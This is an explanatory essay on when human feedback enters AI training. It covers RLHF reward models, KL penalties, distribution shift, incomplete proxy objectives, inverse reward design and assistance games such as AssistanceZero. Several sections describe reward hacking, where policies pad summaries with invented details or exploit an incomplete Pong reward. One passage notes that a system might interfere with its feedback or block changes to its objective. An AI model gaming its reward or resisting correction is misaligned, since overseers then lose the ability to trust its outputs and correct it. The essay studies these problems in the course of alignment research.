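# Online and one-shot human feedback in AI training: what is lost when values are specified once

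## When human feedback can enter training

Developers of AI systems often want behaviour that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, few people could define a good summary of a long post, though most can recognise one. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the system's outputs and a training procedure pushes the system towards the kind they prefer. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of the longer training process that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

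People can make all of those comparisons before training starts, keep making them during training, or continue after the public has begun to use the system. The timing matters because training changes the system, so a judgment of what it wrote last month may not apply to what it writes today.

### From one comparison to a changed model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a summarising system built at OpenAI that shows the whole loop. The system starts as a language model already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The model in training is called the policy because it is a rule for choosing outputs. Given a post, it assigns a probability to every possible summary. A rater reads a post and picks the better of two summaries.

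Her choice becomes training data for another model, the reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the numbers to the choice. If summaries A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

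Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score changes no prediction. This is why Stiennon and colleagues could shift the scale so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of zero.

To train the reward model, the developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose again that A leads by 1. If the rater picks A, the penalty is about 0.31; if she picks B, it is about 1.31, and the resulting push on the scores is nearly three times as strong. Over tens of thousands of comparisons the scores settle where they predict the raters' choices best. They cannot predict them perfectly, since people disagree: on a subset of the comparisons, the researchers agreed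 with one another only about 73% of the time. (That this matches the figure for a gap of 1 is chance.)

In the last step, the policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores each one when it is complete, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring wording more probable. No person reads these summaries. In an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the policy went through two million such trials, while raters supplied about 60,000 choices for summarising. The reward model therefore gave more than thirty scores for every choice a person made.

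### Staying close to the start

A policy that chases the score and nothing else tends to end in gibberish that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the current policy, $\rho$ the starting model, and $\beta$ a number that sets how strongly departures from the starting model are penalized. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 that summary loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of this log ratio over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. According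 to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use a KL penalty in 2026.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a policy that drifts from its starting model. The penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring when it might otherwise collapse into one way of writing, and it keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason points to the main technical worry about early feedback, which is distribution shift. This happens when a system encounters situations that differ from those on which people trained or judged it. As Ziegler and colleagues explain, a reward model that learned from the starting model's samples must later score samples from a policy that may write quite differently.

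If the starting model rarely invents details, raters rarely have reason to penalize invention, and the reward model may learn from them only that fuller summaries are better. If the policy later learns to fill out summaries with made-up details, its score can keep rising while the summaries get worse. The reward model is a proxy objective, a measurable but incomplete stand-in for what people want. Here it leaves out their preference against made-up details, which raters had little reason to express.

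The KL penalty slows this drift, but it measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so it penalises an excellent new way of summarising as much as an equally unfamiliar bad one. Not every shift does harm. Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy on Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles without further training on news. Its summaries came close to the quality of the human-written references. Whether old judgments carry over to new material depends on the material, so someone has to check.

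### Four timings for one assistant

Suppose a company wants to train a summarising assistant and has money for a fixed number of human comparisons. It could use them all on summaries from the starting model, train the reward model once, freeze it, and let the policy learn from its scores. This is one-shot feedback, because all human input comes before training starts. Ziegler and colleagues tested this arrangement as one arm of their study and noted that it makes training much simpler. But raters can express their preferences only by comparing summaries that the starting model happened to write.

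With batched feedback, the company spreads the same budget over several rounds. Raters judge a large set of summaries, the company retrains its models, and raters then judge another set that includes summaries from the new policy. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way, mixing summaries from the current policy with some from the initial policy, the human references and various baselines, and retraining on everything collected so far. They admit that the real project was less orderly than the diagram, with procedures changing as labels accumulated. They used batches partly to control quality, because raters in the earlier project had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. They also used detailed instructions and a shared chat room to keep the raters' standards in line with the researchers'. Commercial practice looks similar. Lambert describes a typical contract in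 which a vendor delivers comparisons every week for about six weeks, and mentions that Meta gathered the data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

In online feedback, people judge the system's current behaviour while it is still training, and it learns from those judgments. Ziegler and colleagues used this method in the other arm of their experiment. Before the run, they set a schedule for how many labels they wanted by each point, with three quarters of the additional labels due by the halfway mark. Raters always had at least a thousand open requests, and training paused if labels fell behind schedule. The reward model was trained once at the outset and retrained 19 times during the run. This could fairly be described as twenty small batches, and the difference between batched and online feedback is a matter of degree that depends on how far the policy moves between one round of human judgments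 and the next.

Finally, the company can keep collecting judgments after release. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose which of two summaries they prefer. They bring documents that no hired rater saw. However, the assistant may not learn from this feedback. Lambert notes that some developers train later models on such choices, while others use them only to compare models. In the latter case, the feedback informs the developer but does not enter training directly.

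Researchers name these timings inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues used "offline" to mean that all labels come from the starting model's samples, which is one-shot feedback. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same people, used "offline" for their alternating rounds, which are batched feedback.

### What "online" can mean

The word "online" causes more trouble, because it covers at least three different things that a training process might receive afresh.

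Training may use new outputs, which the policy writes as it learns and a fixed judge scores. Outputs sampled from the current policy are on-policy data no matter who or what judges them, although Lambert points out that practitioners apply the term loosely to outputs from any model in the same family. Every timing described above includes this step. Even with one-shot feedback, the frozen reward model scores summaries that did not exist when the raters did their work. A developer can therefore correctly call a training run online even if no human has looked at it since it began.

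Training may receive fresh human judgments of the model's current outputs, as in Ziegler and colleagues' online arm. Unlike a frozen reward model, a person who sees the first invented detail can mark it down, and the next version of the reward model can learn from that judgment.

Later feedback may also provide new information about what people want, because their circumstances or their minds have changed. Suppose the company's customers used to read summaries for amusement and now use them to make medical decisions. A summary that used to be good is now dangerously short on detail, though neither the summary nor the policy has changed. Lambert argues in *The Nature of Preferences* that standard reinforcement learning can't account for this because it treats reward as a fixed function of situation and action, whereas human preferences drift with experience. They may drift even within a day's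 labelling, but the usual method treats each comparison as independent of the ones before it.

A company can collect feedback on new outputs without updating its information about what customers need, and vice versa. A rater who applies two-year-old guidelines to this morning's summaries provides a new judgment but no information about what customers now need. A revised guideline provides that information, and the company could apply it to old summaries without sampling new ones.

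Research papers do not always distinguish human feedback from automated feedback. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for choosing among a language model's candidate answers, defines online access as the ability to obtain a reward or preference for any answer to a fixed set of prompts. Its two examples are unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works, and a human in the loop. These are interchangeable for the paper's purpose because both can provide a judgment on demand. They are very different for someone deciding whether to keep paying raters, because a unit test cannot detect that it is checking for the wrong thing.

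So evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Lambert cites several reports that reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh outputs, does slightly better than methods that learn directly from stored comparisons. That is a reason to sample from the current policy, but not to collect new ratings, since both methods can use the same human data. Ziegler and colleagues tested fresh judgments, and found that labels gathered during training helped with summarising but made little difference for simple matters of style. Their result does not show how a system should follow a change in what people want.

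### Judging the answer or the reasoning

The feedback discussed so far is outcome feedback, in which a rater judges an answer or result. A rater can prefer summary A without knowing how the policy produced it. In process-level feedback, the rater judges how the system reached its answer.

An outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers, while a process reward model learns from a label on each step (correct, neutral or incorrect, in the common version that Lambert describes). Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are left when someone gives away four from three boxes of eight. A model writes that three times eight is 25, and that 25 minus four is 20. The final answer is right, but both steps are wrong. The outcome reward model would get one label marking the solution a success, and the process reward model would get two labels marking the steps incorrect.

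Process-level feedback can also apply to more than the steps of a solution. Abram Demski's post *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a scheme that depends on such feedback. He wants people to be able to correct any part of a system that adapts, including the part that interprets their feedback. For example, if a rater keeps choosing the shorter of two summaries, the reward model will probably learn to favor short summaries. If she actually dislikes padding, saying so would change how the system interprets all her choices, past and future. One such remark may be as useful as thousands of comparisons, but a mistaken remark would distort the interpretation of just as many choices.

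What people judge is separate from when they judge it. A company could collect labels on reasoning steps once, or every week for years. Still, advice about how to reason and how to read feedback might stay useful longer than verdicts on particular summaries, so people might be able to give it in advance.

That thought matters most for proposals that begin with an idealised scheme, meaning a definition of aligned behaviour that assumes unlimited computation. Demski uses one such scheme, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), for comparison. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of whom is a person with the same kind of assistants, and so on without end. Nobody can build this, so the practical approximation, iterated amplification, trains a model to imitate a person who has the current model's help, then repeats the process with the improved model.

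Demski's scheme has an idealized definition of where a process should end up and a practical training procedure that approximates it. The definition can assume that all human feedback is given at the start, because it only describes the end point. If the training procedure assumes the same, people can't add what they forgot. Demski concedes that the practical version, as first written, does assume this. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the scheme, had argued before that people need to give feedback online, because giving it all at once is too hard to do well. He thought Demski's ideal might still be acceptable if the feedback was mainly process-level, but he found it fairly worrying.

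## What is lost when values are specified once

Shah's case for online feedback goes back to an analogy he published in January 2019, in which someone tries to program a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without any sensors. This is possible in principle, but the programmer would have to predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, and then work out each turn of the wheel in advance. In practice, some of her predictions would be slightly off, and the errors would compound. A car with sensors can detect that it is drifting and steer back, so its programmer can get by with much worse predictions.

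Specifying an AI system's values once is like programming a car to follow a precomputed route without sensors. The route corresponds to a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. New technology and changes in what people want push the system off course, as wind and traffic push the car. Fresh human data helps correct the system's course, as sensor readings would for the car.

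### Errors that add up

Suppose that at each step the wind pushes the car sideways by up to 0.1 metres. Let $e_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, $u_t$ its steering correction and $d_t$ the push:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + u_t + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le 0.1$$

Without sensors the car cannot measure $e_t$, so it makes no correction, and after 100 steps it may be 10 metres off course. With a sensor it can set $u_t = -e_t$, which cancels the last push, and it is never more than 0.1 metres off course. A car that checks its position every ten steps can drift by up to a metre between checks, and whether that matters depends on the width of the road. A developer who uses batched feedback is in roughly the same situation.

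The drift reaches 10 metres only if every push goes the same way. If the pushes were independent and evenly spread between 0.1 metres left and 0.1 metres right, the typical drift after 100 steps would be only about 0.6 metres, and a plan made in advance might do well enough. So the argument is strongest where errors share a direction. They often will in training, because a policy that finds a kind of output its reward model overrates will produce more of it.

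Shah also appeals to theorems in control theory, the study of such systems. For many motion tasks, engineers can build a feedback controller that is guaranteed to reach its goal even if an adversary pushes against it, as long as the adversary's force is limited. A plan without sensors typically fails under some force. From this he concludes only that a proposal for aligning AI should have some way of getting information about what people want in radically different circumstances. He doesn't conclude that someone has to issue a correction every few seconds.

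The analogy is weaker here because the driver knows where Los Angeles is, whereas people do not fully know what they want, as Shah himself points out. In the equation, this is like a faulty sensor. If the sensor always reads half a metre too far to the right, the car will settle about half a metre to the left of where it should be, and more frequent readings will not help. Likewise, if raters reliably mistake padding for thoroughness, more ratings will teach the policy to pad, because feedback corrects only the errors that the person giving it can see.

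The guarantee also requires that the car can get back to its lane. Sensors can't help a car that has gone off a cliff, and a system that has deleted a customer's archive can't use her complaint to restore it. A system might also have a reason to interfere with the feedback it receives, which an ordinary car does not. By this analogy, continuing feedback helps when mistakes are visible and reversible, and stay small between corrections.

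### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Ambitious value learning is the plan most exposed to this argument. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function that captures what people care about. A system that maximises the right utility function could do better for people than they could do for themselves, whereas one that imitates people can at best match them.

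The definition allows for hopelessly impractical methods because it assumes unlimited computing power and data, including data on how a person would behave in any simulated environment. The post acknowledges that these assumptions set aside several practical problems: a system might act on its utility function before learning has settled, distribution shift might make the function invalid, or training might get stuck on a poor solution. Any practical use of one-shot feedback would have to deal with these problems, so showing that ambitious value learning works under its own assumptions would not show that one-shot feedback works.

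Narrow value learning aims to learn people's subgoals and instrumental values, such as a customer's wish for a two-page report by Thursday. Shah argues that a system that learned only these and then acted alone for a very long time (he suggests centuries) would need a feedback mechanism to keep it on track, because the person's instrumental values would change. A mistake in narrow value learning may spoil one report, and the customer can then complain, whereas ambitious value learning needs a single answer that is right in every situation that ever comes up.

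In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah makes the same complaint about reward functions that developers write by hand. Reinforcement learning treats such a function as an exact specification of the best behaviour in every circumstance, but no developer has checked them all. With human feedback, people instead answer questions about what the system should do in particular situations. This is an improvement even when they answer all the questions before training, though someone still has to choose the situations.

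### An objective with something missing

The car analogy concerns a changing world, but an objective can also fail in an unchanging one because its author left something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such omissions cause serious harm.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. Her utility $U$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person can change the world only through a robot, which receives a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as possible.

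Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

Whether this harms the person depends on her utility function. Suppose two attributes satisfy $a + b = 10$, her utility is $U = \ln a + \ln b$, and the robot is rewarded only for $a$. The last two columns give the marginal utility of each attribute.

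| $a$ | $b$ | $U$ | Gain from more $a$ | Gain from more $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 100 |

From (1, 9) to (5, 5) the proxy works well, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the objective is fine. By (9, 1) all of the gain is gone. After that, the robot gives up more and more utility for tiny increases in $a$, and $U$ can fall without limit. This is over-optimisation, where pushing a proxy too far makes the true goal worse.

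The general condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are feasible within the available resources and at least that good is compact. Compact here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or drops utility below the chosen level. If the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility as low as one likes, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, at least one incomplete proxy lacks this guarantee. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, as in the table, where each extra unit of $a$ is worth less than the one before. By contrast, suppose that $U = a + 2b$ and the robot is rewarded only for $b$. Every unit it moves from $a$ to $b$ makes the person better off, so leaving $a$ out does no harm.

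Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. If the other two can fall to zero but no further, revenue and engagement each end up at about 7.07, and utility is only 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first and then drops below where it started, whichever two attributes are rewarded.

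### How far the theorem reaches

The harm from an incomplete objective depends on how far the neglected attribute can fall, as the philosopher Sven Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The theorem therefore does not mean that every incomplete objective leads to disaster, though it is sometimes read that way. If something stops $b$ from dropping below 2, the robot in the table ends at (8, 2), where $U$ is 2.77. Someone who started at (1, 9) is better off for having used the proxy, though she would have done better still at (5, 5).

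Neth also thinks that the compactness condition excludes too much. It can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, since every feasible state is then above some level of utility. Yet over-optimisation can still happen in such a world. He proposes replacing the condition with Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing would. His example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. It may gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but if their significance falls to nothing, no number of papers will make up for it.

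Neth's condition is easier to check against a real case, and it does not require that things could get worse without limit.

Both versions describe only the end of the process, not how soon the harm begins. They also assume that the robot keeps going until the proxy can rise no further, whereas the KL penalty limits how far a policy changes and developers can stop training early. A reviewers' summary from NeurIPS (2020), which accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, raised a related concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. In a discussion published with the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper, one commenter doubted that maximising expected utility is a good model of the AI systems people would build by default. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to when a given training run will go wrong, but it does explain why good early results are weak evidence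 that a fixed objective is complete.

### What updating the proxy requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the person replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. She still can't include every attribute in each proxy, but she can change which ones she includes. She should choose those with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility for the resources they use. The last two columns of the table show these gains.

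Suppose she starts at (1, 9) and rewards $a$. If she checks after every unit of movement, she will stop the robot at (5, 5), with $U$ at 3.22. If she checks after every three units, she will see (4, 6), where more $a$ is still worth having, and let the robot continue to (7, 3), where $U$ has fallen to 3.04. If she checks only after eight units, she will find the robot at (9, 1) and have gained nothing. The paper's guarantee likewise requires that the robot not change the world too quickly relative to how quickly people react.

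The guarantee also requires an efficient robot, meaning one that reduces an unmentioned attribute only to gain something the proxy rewards. Without this assumption, a robot might destroy most of $b$ for a small gain in $a$ before anyone could respond, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. With an efficient robot, the procedure guarantees improvement but not the best outcome. To guarantee the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to add that the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, which they admit is hard to achieve. They also note that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to change the proxy.

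Neth's objection to the remedy is more damaging than his objection to the theorem. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, but to choose the most sensitive attributes they would have to measure all of them and their effects on true utility. He suggests a weaker rule, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop if things get worse, and try to build a better one. People would then only need to judge whether life is improving, though even that may be hard if harm arrives late or has several causes.

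The case for updating the objective depends on what the rater can notice. A rater who spots an invented detail in a summary can add accuracy to the objective. If the invention is too subtle for her to detect, more rounds of feedback won't add it.

Economists study a similar problem in contracts, which can't specify what should happen in every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to such a contract. The comparison suggests that gaps in an objective are normal, and that developers should plan for them instead of hoping to write a perfect specification.

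### A stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a way to get more out of instructions that people give only once. It treats a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. The system assumes that she probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the training environment, but not that the reward is right everywhere.

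Suppose a developer rewards a summariser for the number of facts it includes, and tests that reward on a system that only copies facts from the post. "Include many facts" and "include many true facts" would lead to the same summaries there, so her choice of reward doesn't show which one she meant. Once the policy can invent facts, the two readings lead to different summaries. A system that tracked both readings could ask her which she meant, or write a summary that does well under both.

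Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their system plan for the worst case among the plausible rewards. For example, a summary full of invented facts might be worth 10 under one interpretation of the reward and −10 under another, while a plain, accurate summary is worth 4 under both. The system would then write the accurate summary. This protects the developer without further feedback from her, which is an advantage of one-shot feedback. But if she did want the riskier option, she gets 6 points less every time, and the system can't make up the difference without new information. The method also works only if the correct interpretation is among those the system considers.

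### Learning while acting

Inverse reward design leaves a system uncertain about what people want, and an assistance game models how to act under that uncertainty. The assistance game replaces a plan that *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes as a naive early idea about alignment, which was to infer a reward function from a large database of human behaviour and train an AI to maximise that function. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan described the thinking behind such plans as choosing an objective, plugging it in and pressing go. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or CHAI (2020), instead calls for machines that have no fixed, known objective and receive information about preferences while they run.

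In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on a goal $\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that both try to maximise as

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the assistant, and $\gamma$ is a number that can give later rewards less weight. The person's policy $\pi_H$ depends on the state and the goal. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ depends on everything that has happened so far, including the person's actions.

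Learning a reward first and acting later is a restricted form of this game. The person first supplies information while the assistant does no work, and then the assistant works without learning anything more from the person. Any policy that follows these restrictions is also allowed in the full game, so the full game's best policy must do at least as well with the same person, though a training algorithm may not find it.

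According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that, if the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard type of problem in which a decision-maker can't see part of the situation. Here, the hidden part is the goal. The assistant can therefore weigh asking a question against any other action by comparing the benefit of the answer with the drawbacks of asking.

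For example, suppose that a job could raise 20 questions about the person's preferences, and that answering each one takes her 0.1 units of effort. Answering them all in advance takes 2.0 units. If only three come up during the job, an assistant that waits to ask will take up only 0.3 units. This advantage shrinks if late questions interrupt her work, and it disappears if each interruption takes more than about 0.57 units on top of the 0.1 for answering. If all 20 questions come up, waiting saves no effort. But asking in advance requires somebody to think of all 20 questions beforehand, and another may still come up during the job.

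An assistant in the full game can also start on work that every plausible answer would require and put off the rest until it learns more. It can learn from actions that nobody intended as feedback, such as a person undoing something it just did. A system that stopped learning before it started work could do neither, because it could not learn from what the person does next.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

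Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on very small problems, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it from blocks, while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

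PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced an assistant that was barely better than none. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so early training mainly taught it to place none. The basic PPO assistant built essentially none of the house, and the best variant built about 7%. The mathematical advantage of the full game is therefore not enough if the algorithm doesn't find a good policy.

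In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does. In the same tests, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200. Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. With a more realistic simulated person, the imitator built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero about 26%.

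Real people also found AssistanceZero more helpful than the imitator, rating it 3.1 out of 5 against 1.7. They rated an expert human 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too tall and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

These results are good evidence that an assistant can usefully learn a person's goal while helping her. They are weaker evidence against RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF comparison. They explain that RLHF would be hard to apply in this setting, where a rater would have to decide, for instance, whether a step left was better than a step up.

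AssistanceZero relied on one-shot feedback in training, so the results also don't show that people need to keep giving feedback during training. The developers recorded 18 sessions with five people, used them to build the simulated person, and trained the assistant with that simulation. The finished assistant still got information from each user, working out her goal from her actions without further training. A developer could likewise collect all the training data in advance and still let the system ask questions in use.

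Training was also easier than it would be for most human goals, because the developers had the plan of every house and could score each block exactly. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues have so far only proposed treating chat messages as actions, having one model play the user, and having another judge the conversation against a written description of the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to deceive the simulated user, because the judge would not be fooled. But the written description and the judge would themselves be proxies, and whatever they left out would be missing from the assistant's training.

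Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study people and assistants who interact many times, and give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting. The person sees a hidden state of the world, and the assistant sees only her actions. Over time, the pair can approach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best joint policies in hindsight. Their total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly in proportion to $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. This limit applies to the hardest cases, so an assistant may do much better on problems with helpful structure, such as houses that resemble one another.

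### Could a better learner fill in the gaps?

A defender of one-shot feedback can reply to all three arguments that a good enough learner might infer the missing values from the initial data, because people's behaviour reveals far more than they put into words.

In the TalkRL interview, Shah describes a robot that arrives on Earth knowing physics but nothing about people. It sees fragile vases standing intact on tables. Vases break easily and do not mend themselves, so somebody has probably been taking care of them, and the robot can infer without being told that it should not knock them over. Shah also thinks it plausible that large language models could provide reward functions with concepts that no programmer could define, such as irony.

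Moreover, the learner may not need exact weights. In the table's example, a learner that includes both attributes but mistakenly gives $a$ twice the weight of $b$ will choose about (6.67, 3.33), where $U$ is 3.10, only 0.12 below the best possible. Leaving $b$ out altogether could lower $U$ far more. So one-shot feedback may do quite well if the initial data reveals everything that matters, even if the weights are rough.

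But to work out what people are trying to do, the learner must also know how they go about it, including their biases, as Filan and Shah discuss on AXRP (2020). One of Shah's examples is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too little weight to the future. Someone might take £50 today over £100 in a month, yet prefer £100 in thirteen months to £50 in twelve. The learner has to decide which choice reflects the person's values and which is a mistake, and seeing more choices of the same kind will not settle it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) argues that an assistant that does not know a person's biases beforehand must infer them as it goes.

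The Minecraft study shows how inaccurate it can be to assume that people simply maximise reward. A simulated builder trained on that assumption completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. When Laidlaw and colleagues combined planning with imitation of the recorded sessions, the simulated builder completed 26%. So data collected in advance can correct a bad model of people, at least for a task in which everyone knows what the finished house should look like.

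The hardest assumption to defend is that the relevant values already exist when the data is collected. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader objects that different life experiences would turn someone into a different person with different values. The author replies that, if so, the idea of finding a person's true utility function has a serious problem. The reader then suggests first learning how people want their lives to go, and inferring their values only from lives of that kind. This relies on people being right about how they want their lives to go, and the reader concedes they may not be.

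Online feedback can register the values a person comes to have, though it does not settle which of her possible future values should count. Standard assistance games also do not fully capture such changes in values, because they keep the goal $\theta$ fixed. The summarising company's customers began to use its summaries for medical decisions after the original raters had finished, and their needs changed. A learner could have inferred the new needs from the old comparisons only by also predicting this change.

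## How often to collect human judgments during training

A team with a fixed labelling budget has to decide how much to spend before training starts and how much to save for later batches or continuous collection. Most of the evidence concerns the distribution shift that begins once labelling stops.

### Pong with early labels only

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the real reward. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained, and the researchers kept drawing new clips from the agent's latest behavior. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward.

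Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. In one version, every comparison came from the beginning of training. A program supplied the labels for these tests, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward, so rater error can't explain the results. Each robot task used 700 labels and five runs, and each game used about 5,500 labels and three runs. The researchers describe the version with only early comparisons as performing poorly. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played volleys that repeated the same sequence forever.

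"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explains that a reward model trained only on judgments from the start of training captured only part of the true reward, because the situations the agent meets change as it learns. In Pong, the missing part was probably the value of winning shots. An untrained agent moves at random, misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so the early clips teach the reward model that a missed ball is bad but very little about winning shots. Once the agent can return every ball, the reward model gives it no further incentive to improve. The labelling program would have preferred winning shots from the start, but the early clips contained few of them.

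In their full method, Christiano and colleagues collected labels fastest at the start of training. For Atari, they gathered 500 comparisons from an untrained policy, then reduced the labelling rate to half its initial level after five million frames and a third after ten million. They wanted a good reward model early but also needed to correct it as the agent reached new situations. The schedule was hard to keep with real people. Contractors worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated their labels in narrow parts of a game, and the researchers attribute a hopping robot's irregular progress to one contractor's odd hours.

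### Summaries, style and the cost of a continuous loop

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues compared one-shot and online collection for language models. The two methods did about equally well at continuing stories in a given style. Raters split 50/50 when the continuation was meant to be cheerful and 52/48 in favour of online when it was meant to be vividly descriptive. Raters preferred the online policy for summaries. It won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles according to the results table, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts.

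On the style tasks, policies trained on 5,000 labels did about as well as those trained on 20,000, so later labels could add little, whatever their source. The summarising result is less certain because human labels made it expensive to repeat training runs. In the same table, a policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 for 60% of Reddit posts. Doubling the labels probably did no harm, so results evidently vary enough between training runs to cast doubt on a 64% win rate.

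Their schedule for the online arm was a formula for the number of labels due before trial $n$:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

$N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training, $N$ is the total number of labels, and $N_\pi$ is the number of trials, which was two million. Suppose 10,000 of 60,000 labels are collected before training. A quarter of the way through the trials, 31,875 labels should have been collected in total. This rises to $10{,}000 + 50{,}000 \times 0.75 = 47{,}500$ at the halfway point and 56,875 at three quarters.

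The 19 retrainings of the reward model came at equal steps in the number of labels. If those steps were 2,500 labels each, the first retraining would come after about 51,000 trials, and the online arm would train against a frozen reward model for the final 447,000, more than a fifth of the run. This schedule makes sense if the policy changes most at the beginning, but it is risky when new behavior appears near the end.

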